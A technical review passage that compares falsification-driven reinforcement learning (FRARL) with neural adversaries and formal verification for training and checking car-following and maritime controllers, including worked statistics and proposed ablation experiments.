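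The name comes from the refitting step. Let ξ be a scenario, p_θ the current distribution with adjustable parameters θ, and q an unknown ideal distribution that favours scenarios with low robustness. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

D(q, p_θ) = ∫ q(ξ)·log( q(ξ) / p_θ(ξ) ) dξ

The logarithm of the ratio splits into log q(ξ) minus log p_θ(ξ), and only the second term depends on θ. That term gives the cross-entropy, −∫ q(ξ)·log p_θ(ξ) dξ. Since q is unknown, the retained scenarios ξ₁ to ξ_m stand in for it, and the program chooses θ to maximise

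(1/m)·[ log p_θ(ξ₁) + … + log p_θ(ξ_m) ]

The solution is simple for common distributions. A Gaussian takes the mean and standard deviation of the retained samples. A piecewise-uniform distribution divides the range into cells and gives each cell a probability equal to its share of the retained samples. Wang and colleagues describe a combination of the two.

In this invented example, the lead vehicle starts 16 metres ahead of the follower at the same speed and brakes at a constant strength. The follower brakes too gently when the lead vehicle brakes moderately hard, but reacts strongly to very hard braking. The robustness value is simplified to the smallest gap during the run. The program draws ten braking strengths from an initial Gaussian with a mean of 5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 3 m/s², then ranks them by robustness.

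| Braking strength (m/s²) | Robustness value (m) | Retained |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 7.2 | 1.5 | yes |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | yes |
| 4.4 | 4.8 | no |
| 8.3 | 5.0 | no |
| 3.6 | 6.8 | no |
| 9.5 | 8.5 | no |
| 2.7 | 9.0 | no |
| 1.9 | 11.0 | no |
| 0.8 | 13.8 | no |

None of the ten scenarios ends in a crash, but the robustness values show that strengths near 6 m/s² are the most dangerous. The three retained strengths have a mean of (6.1 + 7.2 + 5.3)/3 = 6.2 and a standard deviation of 0.78, which become the parameters of the new Gaussian.

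Suppose the follower crashes only when the braking strength is between 6.3 and 6.7 m/s². A draw from the original distribution has about a 5 per cent chance of falling in that range, and a draw from the new one has about a 19 per cent chance. The chance of at least one crash in ten draws therefore rises from 38 to 88 per cent after one round.

Narrowing the distribution can also hide failures. If the follower had another flaw that appeared only above 9 m/s², about one draw in 6,000 from the new distribution would reach it. The program would keep finding the failure near 6.5 m/s² and probably miss the other one. Ten counterexamples added to training from one search may therefore all be variations of the same crash. Wang and colleagues do not report how much their counterexamples differed from one another.

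Cross-entropy is only one of the optimisers in S-TaLiRo. *ARCH-COMP 2020* (Ernst et al., 2020) describes a competition between falsification tools in which S-TaLiRo used another optimiser, with adaptive restarts, on nearly every benchmark.

### Other searches on cruise control

A neural network can also search for failures, with the robustness value as its reward. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, used one to test a hand-written cruise controller in the driving simulator CARLA. At each step, their adversary observes the gap and both speeds, then chooses one of three accelerations for the lead vehicle. If the lead vehicle's speed leaves set limits, the adversary receives a penalty instead of the robustness-based reward. The rule being tested requires 4.7 metres between the two front bumpers. The cars are 4.54 metres long, so the controller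 violates the rule only when the gap between the cars is less than 16 centimetres.

One adversary was trained with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. It had a success rate of 54.8 per cent and took 1.93 hours to run. A version that stored the estimates in a table reached 55.79 per cent but took 4.83 hours. An episode lasted about 30 seconds, so the faster version probably needed fewer than 250 episodes.

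Qin and colleagues argue that a learned adversary is more useful than a fixed counterexample because it can react. They illustrate this with a chase on a grid, in which the pursuer traps its target by moving up three times and left twice. The same five moves fail if the target starts elsewhere. A pursuer trained on a 4×4 grid caught its target from 68 per cent of the starting positions, and from 72.5 per cent when the target could move faster than in training. On a 10×10 grid, the rate fell to 9 per cent. A learned adversary can therefore still work after some changes to the tested system without further training, while a falsification tool must search again after any change. Qin and colleagues did not run a falsification tool on their cruise controller, so their results do not show which approach finds failures faster.

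*Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (Favrin, Nenchev and Cenedese, 2021) uses a neural network to choose a complete scenario before the run starts, as a falsification tool does. The scenario consists of the follower's initial speed, the initial gap and five periods of constant acceleration for the lead vehicle. A simple model of the two cars is used to exclude starting positions from which no controller could avoid a crash, and a search on that model supplies the network with promising scenarios.

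In the simulation used by Favrin and colleagues, the follower can brake at only 3.5 m/s², but the lead vehicle can brake at 7.9 m/s². Two cars at 30 m/s therefore need about 71 metres between them, even if the follower reacts instantly. Wang and colleagues assume that both cars brake equally well, and their formula requires 9 metres. Applying that formula to the cruise controller of Favrin and colleagues would have produced many crashes that the controller could not have prevented.

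The neural network and the model-based search, each used alone, found the most obvious failure, in which the lead vehicle brakes fully at the start. Learning with prior knowledge found a less obvious scenario with a higher reward, which led to a collision after about 16 seconds. This is one example with one controller, but it shows that different searches can find different failures in the same system. Favrin and colleagues point out that a search that finds no failures does not prove the controller safe.

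In *Computationally Efficient Safety Falsification of Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues use more knowledge of car following. Their program grows a tree of possible situations, each with the positions and speeds of both cars. At every step it picks a random gap and relative speed as a target, finds the situation in the tree nearest to that target, and chooses the lead car's acceleration that brings the situation closest to it.

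In some situations, the follower can no longer avoid a collision if the lead vehicle brakes fully. Once the tree reaches one of these unsafe situations, the program makes the lead vehicle brake fully and does not have to search any further for a crash.

Well-designed controllers rarely get into unsafe situations, so the program can also start from an unsafe situation and work backwards to a safe one. The controller cannot run in reverse, so the program guesses the follower's earlier accelerations. It then simulates forwards and discards the guess if the controller would not drive into danger. Koschi and colleagues report that searching backwards takes significantly less time than searching forwards and succeeds even against sophisticated cruise controllers. Wang and colleagues note that FRARL could use other falsification methods. The backward search is designed for car following, so it might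 supply failing scenarios faster than a general-purpose search.

Reachability analysis calculates which initial states can lead to an unsafe outcome under some possible disturbance, and its answers are exact for the model it uses. *Reinforcement Learning as an Alternative to Reachability Analysis* points out that the method requires an analytical model, which driving simulators often lack, and that the computation it needs grows rapidly with the number of variables. The method also handles saturation poorly, where a command reaches a limit such as maximum braking. In a test on a cruise controller, reinforcement learning identified largely the same dangerous states as reachability analysis, and it could handle saturation. Preliminary data also suggested that it needed less computation. The overlap is evidence that a learned falsifier can find most of the dangerous states, at least in a problem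 small enough to check exactly.

### Cross-entropy against a learned attacker

Chang and colleagues compared the cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning. Their adversary tries to bring two of the cars behind it too close together. Those cars use adaptive cruise control and can change lanes. The cross-entropy method chooses the parameters of a prepared scenario template. The reinforcement learning adversary uses soft actor-critic and controls steering and acceleration from simulated laser-scanner readings. The table shows averages over four runs of 1,000 samples each, with hourly rates calculated from the reported time per simulation.

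| Road | Method | Counterexamples per 1,000 samples | Seconds per simulation | Counterexamples per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane platoon | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Single-lane platoon | Learned attacker | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Multi-lane highway | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Multi-lane highway | Learned attacker | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

On the single-lane road, cross-entropy found about five times as many counterexamples per sample as the learned attacker. On the multi-lane road, the learned attacker found about 30 per cent more. Chang and colleagues suggest that the template partly explains the platoon result, because it already steers the sampler towards certain behaviour. Cross-entropy found more counterexamples per hour on both roads because its simulations took much less time.

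The number of counterexamples does not measure how varied or realistic they are. Chang and colleagues conclude that the learned attacker covered the range of failures slightly better. Both of their coverage measures support this in the platoon, but only one does on the multi-lane road. The attacker also drove more like a normal car on average, but the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

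FRARL's task is more like the platoon than the highway because it has a single lane and a lead vehicle that only speeds up and slows down, so cross-entropy is a reasonable choice for it. However, FRARL's follower changes throughout training, unlike the cruise controllers in Chang and colleagues' test, which did not learn.

### The FRARL algorithm

FRARL is ordinary PPO training with a falsification search added to the loop. In the table, E is the environment that supplies the training scenarios, t is the number of time steps the policy has trained on, and T is the planned number. The line numbers refer to Wang and colleagues' pseudocode.

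| Lines | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat everything below until t reaches T. |
| 2–5 | Run the current policy in E, in several simulations if desired, and estimate the advantage of each action. |
| 6–8 | Update the policy and value estimate with PPO, and add the time steps to t. |
| 9 | If t has not yet passed the starting point for falsification, go back to line 1. |
| 10 | Reset the distribution over scenarios to its starting parameters. |
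| 11–14 | Draw a starting state and acceleration signal for the lead vehicle, run the current policy in that scenario and compute the robustness value. |
| 15–17 | Refit the distribution, and repeat from line 11 for a set number of iterations. |
| 18 | Replace E with an environment built from the scenario found, then go back to line 1. |

As in RARL, the follower first trains on recorded traffic alone for 200,000 steps. Wang and colleagues then call S-TaLiRo every ten iterations to compute ten traces that make the current policy break the rule. Each trace consists of a starting position, starting speed and acceleration signal. The simulator uses randomly chosen traces from these to control the lead vehicle while PPO training continues.

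The follower still trains on the BA or ACC reward, and the formal rule affects it only through the choice of scenarios.

### What the description leaves open

The pseudocode differs from the main text in three ways. Once falsification has begun, the pseudocode runs a search after every PPO update, whereas the text has one search every ten iterations. The pseudocode stops after T steps, but in the text the procedure repeats until the policy no longer violates the rule. Line 18 also passes on a single scenario, which need not be a failure, instead of ten failing traces.

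The most important uncertainty is how much recorded traffic remains in training. Read literally, line 18 replaces the environment completely, so the follower would see no more recorded traffic after the first search. Wang and colleagues say that the simulator picks the failing traces at random, but not whether it also picks recordings, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess the proportion. The proportion could matter, because one of the followers that Kuutti and colleagues trained against a fixed adversary began to crash in ordinary driving. FRARL's followers rarely failed in recorded traffic, so whatever mixture Wang and colleagues used did not cause forgetting on that scale.

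Wang and colleagues also don't explain what happens to old traces. If each search replaces the previous ten, the follower could lose its ability to handle an earlier manoeuvre, though the next search starts afresh and might find that manoeuvre again. Late in training, S-TaLiRo may not find ten failures, and they don't say what happens then. It could return near misses, since it always keeps the least robust scenario.

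The number of searches is uncertain because the reported batch size can be read in two ways. Wang and colleagues trained each policy for a million steps, 800,000 of them after falsification began, and report a batch size of 128. In their pseudocode, a batch contains all the driving from one iteration. The ten iterations between searches would then last only 1,280 steps, or about two and a half full-length runs, so most of the ten traces from each search would never appear in training. There would be 625 searches and 6,250 traces in all. But many PPO programs divide each iteration's driving into smaller batches, and 128 may be the size of one of those. With 2,048 steps per iteration, a common setting, there would be about 40 full-length runs between searches, and only 39 searches and 390 traces in all.

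### What replacing the neural adversary saves and costs

RARL needs a second neural network, which has thousands of weights if it is the same size as the follower's. A cross-entropy search has far fewer parameters to adjust. If a scenario consists of a starting position, a starting speed and ten accelerations, each drawn from its own Gaussian, the search adjusts 24 parameters, 12 means and 12 standard deviations.

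Wang and colleagues also emphasise that FRARL needs no hand-designed reward for the adversary. This saves little work compared with their own RARL adversary, whose reward was the follower's with the sign reversed, but it saves more compared with an adversary that has a separate reward for causing crashes. Someone still has to write the safety rule, which for these two tasks is one short formula.

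A more important advantage in the BA task is that the search avoids the RARL adversary's sparse reward, because robustness values also distinguish between safe runs. This advantage comes from the robustness values, not the cross-entropy method. RARL could also use a robustness-based reward for its adversary, as Qin and colleagues did for their neural adversary.

The main drawback of falsification is the extra simulation. The search has to simulate every scenario it tries, and the follower learns nothing from these runs. The runs do not count towards t, so an FRARL policy has used more simulation than a PPO policy with the same number of training steps. RARL also uses extra simulation that the step count leaves out, because its adversary needs driving data for its own updates.

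Wang and colleagues do not report how many simulations their searches needed. If we assume 100 simulations per trace, at the 0.3 seconds per simulation that Favrin and colleagues report for theirs, the searches would add about 3 hours to training for 390 traces and about 52 hours for 6,250. A point-mass simulator may well be faster, but a detailed one would be much slower. At the 30 seconds per episode in Qin and colleagues' CARLA tests, even 390 traces would take almost two weeks without parallel simulation.

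The search in FRARL starts again from its original distribution each time, whereas a neural adversary keeps what it has learned when the follower changes. Restarting wastes computation if the follower's weaknesses have barely changed since the last search, but it may also help because the search is not tied to a manoeuvre that worked earlier. Carrying over part of the old distribution would be a compromise, though the search might then keep finding the same kind of crash.

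The traces are also fixed. If the follower learns to brake half a second earlier, the lead vehicle still accelerates and brakes at the same moments, and the scenario may no longer be dangerous. A neural adversary could respond by braking later or harder. The search also uses a deterministic policy while training uses a stochastic one, so a trace that caused a crash in the search may end safely in training. Both effects reduce the follower's practice at the failure until the next search finds new traces.

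## How much does each kind of training reduce violations, and why?

FRARL's policies broke the safety rule far less often than any others that Wang and colleagues trained, even though its failing scenarios become outdated between searches. The cause is less clear than the size of the difference, because FRARL and RARL differ in several ways at once.

### Three kinds of training, two tasks

Wang and colleagues call the policies trained only on recorded traffic "PPO", although all three methods train the follower with the PPO algorithm. All policies train for one million steps, the first 200,000 on recorded traffic without an adversary.

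For each method and task, the team trained ten policies with different random seeds, for a total of 60. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The team then tested each policy, with its weights fixed and its randomness off, on 28,037 scenarios from highD recordings held back from training and on another 28,037 in which the simulator picked the lead vehicle's accelerations at random from a set range. No method used such random scenarios in training.

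| Task | Failure | Test scenarios | PPO | RARL | FRARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA | Collision | Recorded | 4.59% | 2.70% | 0.015% |
| BA | Collision | Random | 6.05% | 3.59% | 0.025% |
| BA | Reversing | Recorded | 0.34% | 0.009% | 0 |
| BA | Reversing | Random | 0.40% | 0.026% | 0.0018% |
| ACC | Collision | Recorded | 0.24% | 0.17% | 0 |
| ACC | Collision | Random | 0.33% | 0.26% | 0 |
| ACC | Reversing | Recorded | 0.005% | 0 | 0 |
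| ACC | Reversing | Random | 0.028% | 0.013% | 0 |

In the recorded BA scenarios, the average PPO policy collided about 1,287 times, the average RARL policy 757 times and the average FRARL policy 4 times. If every scenario lasted the full 20 seconds, that would be one crash every 7 minutes for PPO, every 12 minutes for RARL and every 37 hours for FRARL. In the ACC task, the counts on recorded traffic were 67 for PPO, 48 for RARL and 0 for FRARL.

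RARL reduced BA collisions by 41 per cent on both recorded traffic and random scenarios, and ACC collisions by 29 per cent on recorded traffic and 21 per cent on random scenarios. It reduced reversing in the BA task much more, by 97 per cent on recorded traffic and 94 per cent on random scenarios. This may be because the highD recordings contain hardly any stationary traffic and so give a policy little practice at stopping, whereas an adversary can make the lead vehicle stop.

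Wang and colleagues say that FRARL has a greater advantage in the random scenarios, which they take to suggest that it generalises better to unknown situations. In the BA task, its advantage over PPO is greater on random scenarios in percentage points but smaller as a ratio. FRARL's collision rate is 6.0 points below PPO's on random scenarios and 4.6 points below on recorded ones, while PPO collided 242 times as often as FRARL on random scenarios and 306 times as often on recorded ones. The random scenarios were harder for all three methods. FRARL's gain clearly carries over to them, but the figures don't show that falsification helps more with unfamiliar traffic than with familiar traffic.

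### How certain are the zeros?

A policy with no failures in 28,037 scenarios may still fail occasionally. If it fails with probability p and the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^28,037. This chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0107 per cent, or one failure in 9,400 scenarios. Any lower failure rate would be compatible with a clean test. This bound is not far below FRARL's measured collision rate of 0.015 per cent in the BA task, so for any single policy, zero failures in the ACC task is weaker evidence than it seems.

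Pooling the ten policies gives 280,370 runs and a bound ten times lower, but these runs are not independent. All ten policies were run on the same recordings, and drivers on the same stretch of motorway often brake for the same reason.

The number of policies matters more. Even if all ten policies pass such a test, as many as 26 per cent of training runs could still produce a policy that fails it, by the same calculation with 10 in place of 28,037. Published averages also don't show how failures are spread across policies. PPO's 4.59 per cent could mean that all ten policies crash at about that rate, or that one crashes in 46 per cent of scenarios and the other nine never do. If two bad policies out of ten caused all of RARL's collisions in the ACC task, another method with the same 20 per cent risk of a bad policy would still produce ten good ones about 11 per cent of the time.

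Wang and colleagues report that the FRARL learning curves varied less between seeds, but they give no spread for the final failure rates. A Welch test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, can show how small that spread must be for a difference to be significant. With ten policies per method, RARL's improvement over PPO on recorded BA scenarios would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level if the standard deviation between policies was below about 2 percentage points. For the ACC task, the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.075 points. FRARL's lead over RARL in the BA task is much more robust, and would remain significant with a standard deviation of up to 3.7 points among the RARL policies if the FRARL policies varied little.

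### A better reward did more than a neural adversary

PPO trained without an adversary has a collision rate on recorded traffic of 4.59 per cent with the BA reward and 0.24 per cent with the ACC reward, which is 19 times lower. On random scenarios, the rate with the ACC reward is 18 times lower. The policies have the same network, training traffic and number of training steps. Adding a neural adversary to the BA task reduced collisions by a factor of only 1.7, and the resulting RARL policies still crashed 11 times as often as the PPO policies with the ACC reward.

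The ACC reward could help in two ways. It falls as the follower gets too close, so the controller gets feedback long before a crash. Keeping the safe distance is also a stricter standard than avoiding a crash, because it leaves the follower room to stop. The results do not separate the two effects.

FRARL prevents collisions that the ACC reward alone does not. On recorded traffic, FRARL with the BA reward had one-sixteenth as many collisions as PPO with the ACC reward, and training FRARL with the ACC reward eliminated the rest.

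Some of FRARL's success in the BA task may come from making up for the sparse BA reward. On recorded traffic, about 19 out of 20 test runs of a PPO policy end with a return of 0, and such runs give the policy little to learn from. Failing scenarios produce penalties far more often, so the policy can learn more from the same number of training steps. If this were the main benefit, FRARL should help less when the reward is already graded. The ACC results can't test that prediction because collisions dropped to zero, which leaves no ratio to compare.

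### The car that stops

A useless BA policy can also get a perfect score. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s with the minimum starting gap of 7.5 metres. The follower immediately brakes fully and stops after 2.5 seconds and 31 metres, while the lead vehicle carries on. After 20 seconds the follower is standing on the highway, 476 metres behind, with a reward of 0, no violation and no steps inside the safe distance.

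A neural network that outputs an acceleration has difficulty keeping the simulated car still, since even −0.01 m/s² pushes it into reverse. The network could easily learn to avoid this by crawling forwards at walking pace, because the car's speed is one of its inputs. Nothing in the BA reward would discourage crawling.

Wang and colleagues do not report how fast their followers drove. A car that stopped would score very well on every measure they do report, with high reward, few collisions and few steps below the safe distance. The reversing rates suggest that some policies did brake to a standstill. A car must stop before it can reverse, and lead vehicles in highD rarely stop, yet the average PPO policy in the BA task reversed in about 95 recorded scenarios. FRARL's policies never reversed on recorded traffic, perhaps because they seldom stopped or because they had learned to stop without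 reversing.

The ACC results are more reassuring. A stationary follower loses 0.05 reward per step behind a moving leader, or 25 over a full run, compared with 1 for a crash. The plotted ACC rewards range only from −3.5 to 0, so none of the methods produced followers that routinely stood still. Slow driving is harder to exclude, because a follower at half the leader's speed loses only about 2 per run. Reporting average speed would settle this for both tasks. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does so for a different driving task, listing average speed next to success and collision rates in normal and adversarial traffic.

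### Low reward or too little signal?

Wang and colleagues attribute FRARL's lead over RARL to the kind of scenario each adversary searches for. RARL's neural adversary searches for scenarios where the follower's reward is low, which need not be dangerous. Once the follower drives well, they argue, RARL has difficulty making it any safer, whereas FRARL's falsification tool keeps searching until it finds a dangerous scenario.

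This is plausible for the ACC task, where the adversary can get more reward from a hesitant follower than from a crash. Reward and safety can diverge in other driving tasks. *Adv-BMT* (2025) trains driving policies on generated collision scenarios. When tested on such scenarios, the policy trained with one of the older generators had the highest reward among the baselines, but also a higher collision rate.

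The explanation does not work for the BA task, where only a violation lowers the follower's reward. Yet the gap in collisions between RARL (2.70 per cent) and FRARL (0.015 per cent) is by far the largest on this task.

A more likely cause in the BA task is the neural adversary's sparse reward, which gives no credit for a near miss, whereas the falsification tool uses robustness values to search for a crash. A neural adversary could use these values too. Favrin and colleagues gave theirs a reward of exp(−ρ), where ρ is the robustness value, so a run with a value of 2 gets 0.14, one with 0.5 gets 0.61 and any violation gets more than 1.

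The BA adversary also had very little driving to learn from. The follower trained for 800,000 steps after the initial phase, and the adversary got one update for every ten of the follower's. If both collected the same amount of driving per update, the adversary learned from 80,000 steps, which is 160 full-length runs or 53 minutes of driving. At a failure rate of about 5 per cent, only about eight of those runs would end in failure, unless the adversary quickly became better at causing failures.

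If PPO's value function learns that short gaps tend to precede crashes, the adversary gets some credit for closing the gap even in runs that end safely. But the value function has to learn this from the same handful of crashes.

*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) provides some evidence of how much a sparse reward can hinder such an adversary. The adversary controls a pedestrian at a crossing and the errors in an approaching car's observations, and it searches for the most probable way to cause a collision. In the easiest version, the adversary was penalized less for an attempt without a collision if the pedestrian and the car ended up close together. An adversary trained with PPO found collisions quickly, and its best one was more probable than those found by two tree-search methods.

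In the second version, Koren and Kochenderfer removed the distance term. The PPO adversary then found no collision in 100 rounds of training, but both tree searches still found one. In the third version, they also doubled the number of time steps to 100, and only go-explore, a tree search that returns to earlier points in a run and explores from there, found a collision. Runs in the BA task last up to 500 steps.

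The experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the pedestrian also started further from the car's lane in the two harder versions. Average behaviour led to a collision in the first version but not in the others. The adversary also loses points for improbable actions, which can lead it away from collisions, while the BA adversary does not. The BA adversary's problem is probably milder, since followers trained on recorded traffic crash in about one run in 20 even without an adversary.

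### Starting positions, tuning and effort

The falsification tool controls more of the scenario than the neural adversary does. It chooses the lead vehicle's starting position, while in the other environments the simulator places the lead vehicle at random, between the safe distance and 40 metres beyond it. Only 5 per cent of random starts fall within 2 metres of the safe distance, where the follower has least time to react, but the tool can start every scenario there. Wang and colleagues write that the adversaries also set the lead vehicle's initial speed, but don't explain how a network that chooses accelerations step by step would do this. A breakdown of test collisions by starting gap would show how much these close starts matter.

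Tuning could also have affected the comparison, because the default settings that all three methods share may suit one better than another. RARL must balance two learning networks, so it may be more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Wang and colleagues did choose the ratio of ten follower updates to one adversary update by experiment.

The methods also differ in how much simulation they use. Assuming 100 simulations per trace, as before, and the lower estimate of 390 traces, the falsification tool would have tried 39,000 scenarios. That is more than 200 times the neural adversary's estimated 160 runs. The true ratio could be much smaller or larger, because Wang and colleagues do not report how much simulation their searches used.

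The FRARL study also didn't include a baseline trained on hard braking that wasn't designed to exploit the follower's weaknesses. The reinforcement learning policy in the Surrey group's tests was trained on a scripted emergency about once an hour, and adversaries rarely made it crash. Scripted emergencies might therefore provide some of FRARL's benefit without any search.

### A successor at sea

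No replication of the braking and cruise-control comparison appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. A related paper, *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* (2025), trains the lead car and other nearby vehicles to jointly attack a learned controller that can swerve as well as brake, but it does not repeat the comparison of training methods.

The closest successor, *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025), trains a vessel to reach a goal while obeying the international rules on when to give way. Althoff co-wrote both this study and the FRARL paper. At each training iteration, a search program generates 16 new scenarios, using up to 320 simulations for each to find a violation. The new scenarios replace the oldest in a pool of 1,024, from which training draws at random. The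 FRARL paper specifies neither its search budget nor what happens to old scenarios. The maritime study also converts distances, angles and speeds into times before computing robustness, to reduce the scale problem.

The comparison is also stricter. The baseline trains on random encounters because dangerous ones are rare in recorded maritime data. Müller and colleagues tuned the baseline's PPO settings over 90 runs and reused them for the falsification-trained policies, so any advantage from the tuning goes to the baseline. They trained ten policies per method and report the spread. The table gives the range of averages for three search methods, which performed almost identically.

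| Test scenarios | Measure | Baseline | Trained with falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Random | Had to give way | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Random | Obeyed the rules when it had to give way | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Random | No violation, all scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Falsified | Had to give way | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Falsified | Obeyed the rules when it had to give way | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
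| Falsified | No violation, all scenarios | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |

Falsification made the ships more likely to give way correctly when they had to. Their robustness values in those situations, averaged for each policy, improved significantly in a Welch test. But the ships also got into such situations more often, so the share of all random scenarios with a violation fell only from 4.3 per cent to between 3.4 and 3.7 per cent, less than the typical variation between policies. The comparable measure for cars is the violation rate, which FRARL cut more than 300-fold in the BA task on recorded traffic.

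The benefit was larger in the falsified scenarios, where violations fell from 42 to 13 per cent. Those scenarios came from the training pools of the falsification-trained policies, so these policies may have trained on some of them.

After falsification training, the share of ships that reached their goal in random scenarios fell from 75 to about 45 per cent, even though the reward favours reaching it. Müller and colleagues describe a trade-off between obeying the rules and reaching the goal, and their examples show the falsification-trained ship making wider evasive manoeuvres. If falsification training caused a similar loss of usefulness in the BA task, the published figures would not show it. The ship study has no neural adversary, so it can't help explain why RARL did worse than FRARL.

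### Separating the causes

Wang and colleagues did not run a new falsification search against their finished policies. They avoided adversarial and falsified test scenarios because any policy is bound to score badly in them. That is a good reason not to compare average rewards on such scenarios, but they could still have run a new search of the same length against each frozen policy and counted the violations, much as the Surrey group did with newly trained adversaries. FRARL training is supposed to continue until the policy no longer violates the rule, but Wang and colleagues did not publish what the last searches found. Even the ACC policies with no test failures might therefore fail in scenarios that the tool could still find.

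An experiment could test the explanations by changing one part of the training at a time:

| Change to the training | Explanation tested | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| RARL on BA: reward the adversary for lower robustness values | The adversary's reward is too sparse | Collisions fall towards FRARL's rate |
| RARL on BA: let the adversary choose the starting gap and speed | The falsification tool benefits from harder starts | Collisions fall towards FRARL's rate |
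| RARL on BA: give the adversary as many runs as the falsification tool | The adversary has too little practice | Collisions fall towards FRARL's rate |
| FRARL on BA: pick scenarios at random and keep those that fail | Robustness values make the search effective | Collisions rise |
| PPO on BA: add scripted full braking to the recorded traffic | Any hard braking is enough | Collisions fall towards FRARL's rate |
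| RARL on ACC: reward the adversary only for violations | The adversary seeks low reward instead of danger | Collisions fall |

Each variant would need at least ten policies, with the results and average speed reported for each one. The BA reward would need a small penalty for driving much more slowly than the lead vehicle, so that stopping no longer earns a perfect score. Each frozen policy should be tested on the recorded and random scenarios, and also in a new search that uses a different falsification method and a fixed number of simulations.

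The last row of the table can help distinguish the two main explanations, which predict opposite results. If Wang and colleagues are right, an adversary that earns nothing from slow driving should concentrate on causing crashes and produce a safer follower. But the change also makes the adversary's reward sparse, so if a lack of guidance limits RARL, the follower should have more collisions than before.

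## Can formal verification find failures that falsification misses?

A falsification search that finds no failures does not prove a controller safe, and neither do FRARL's zero collisions in the ACC tests. Formal verification can prove safety because it uses mathematics to examine all the states of a model together, including states that no simulation has reached. The proof does not cover anything the model leaves out.

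One common approach, closed-loop verification, analyzes the controller and the car together. Starting from a set of states, the program calculates a set that contains every state the car could be in one step later, then repeats this for each step. The calculated sets are usually somewhat too large, and the excess can build up until they include collisions that cannot happen. Guarantees from such tools therefore often cover only a few seconds of driving. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that a cruise controller must be safe however long the trip lasts. A guarantee without a time limit is usually called an infinite time-horizon guarantee. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) gives the example of a car that must always stay on the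 road.

### Proving which actions are safe

Teuber and colleagues obtain such a guarantee by dealing with the physics before they look at the network. In their cruise-control example, the car ahead drives at a constant speed, and the controller's car follows at gap p and closing speed c. At least every T seconds, the controller chooses a braking strength b, up to a maximum of B. A negative b means acceleration. The method has four steps:

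1. **Define the safe states.** A car closing at speed c needs a distance of c²/(2B) to match the leader's speed under full braking. A state is safe if the gap is positive and at least that long.
2. **Define the permitted actions.** Full braking is always permitted. Any other action is permitted only if the car would still be in a safe state after T seconds of it, which means that p − c·T + b·T²/2 > (c − b·T)²/(2B). A further condition rules out a collision during those T seconds.
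3. **Prove that permitted actions keep the car safe.** If the car is in a safe state now, every permitted action leaves it in one at the next decision, and so on without end. Teuber and colleagues carry out this proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer control with continuous motion.
4. **Check the network.** A program looks for a safe state in which the network chooses a forbidden action. If it proves that there is none, the proof from step 3 applies to the network too.

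The first three steps do not involve the network, so engineers can reuse them each time they retrain it.

Teuber and colleagues set T to 0.1 seconds and B to 100. With these values, a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25 is a safe state, because full braking needs only 25²/200, or about 3.1, of the gap. The table shows which actions the rule permits.

| Braking strength | Gap after 0.1 s | Closing speed after 0.1 s | Gap needed by then | Permitted |
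|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 25 | 3.13 | no |
| 20 | 2.60 | 23 | 2.65 | no |
| 30 | 2.65 | 22 | 2.42 | yes |
| 100 | 3.00 | 15 | 1.13 | yes |

### Checking every input at once

The networks in this example consist of ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. As long as the same units stay at zero, the network computes a single linear formula. The possible inputs therefore divide into regions with straight edges, with one formula for each region. A program can check an entire region in one calculation, without sampling points from it.

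Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the safety rule contains squared terms. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N³V, therefore first replaces the curves with straight lines that err on the side of caution. This produces false alarms, so the tool then tests each alarm against the exact rule. For one network, it discarded between 1,306 and 5,658 false alarms, depending on how it drew the lines. Teuber and colleagues prove that this procedure reports a network as unsafe if and only if the network chooses a forbidden action somewhere in the range they check.

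One study trained two cruise controllers with PPO and checked them at gaps of up to 100 and relative speeds of up to 200 in either direction. Its running times cover four settings of the verification tool.

| Network | Hidden layers | Verdict | Running time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2 layers of 64 units | none stated | 47–92 |
| Larger | 4 layers of 64 units | unsafe on about 3% of inputs | 87–300 |
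| Larger, retrained | 4 layers of 64 units | safe outside one small region | 70–277 |

Teuber and colleagues give running times for the smaller network but do not say whether it passed verification. The larger network failed, and simulations starting from the unsafe regions ended in crashes. One crash followed a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, the same state as in the worked example. Braking harder at that point would still have prevented the crash.

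### Retraining on the unsafe regions

Teuber and colleagues then trained the larger network further, starting about 13 per cent of the runs inside the regions where the tool had found forbidden actions, a share they chose because it worked best. After two rounds, the network was safe except where the gap was below 0.08 and the relative speed was between −2 and 0.1. An emergency-braking program can take over in that region. Full braking is always permitted, so the proof still holds for the network and the braking program together.

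A randomly chosen safe state would fall inside the remaining region about once in 120,000 draws, so a test with random starting states could easily miss it. A search guided by robustness values would have a better chance of finding it.

Like FRARL, this procedure trains the policy on its own failures, but it starts from a complete list of the unsafe regions instead of the failures that a search finds. Teuber and colleagues also check the result. The experiment does not show how much the list contributed, because they retrained only one network and did not compare it with one that received the same extra training from random starts.

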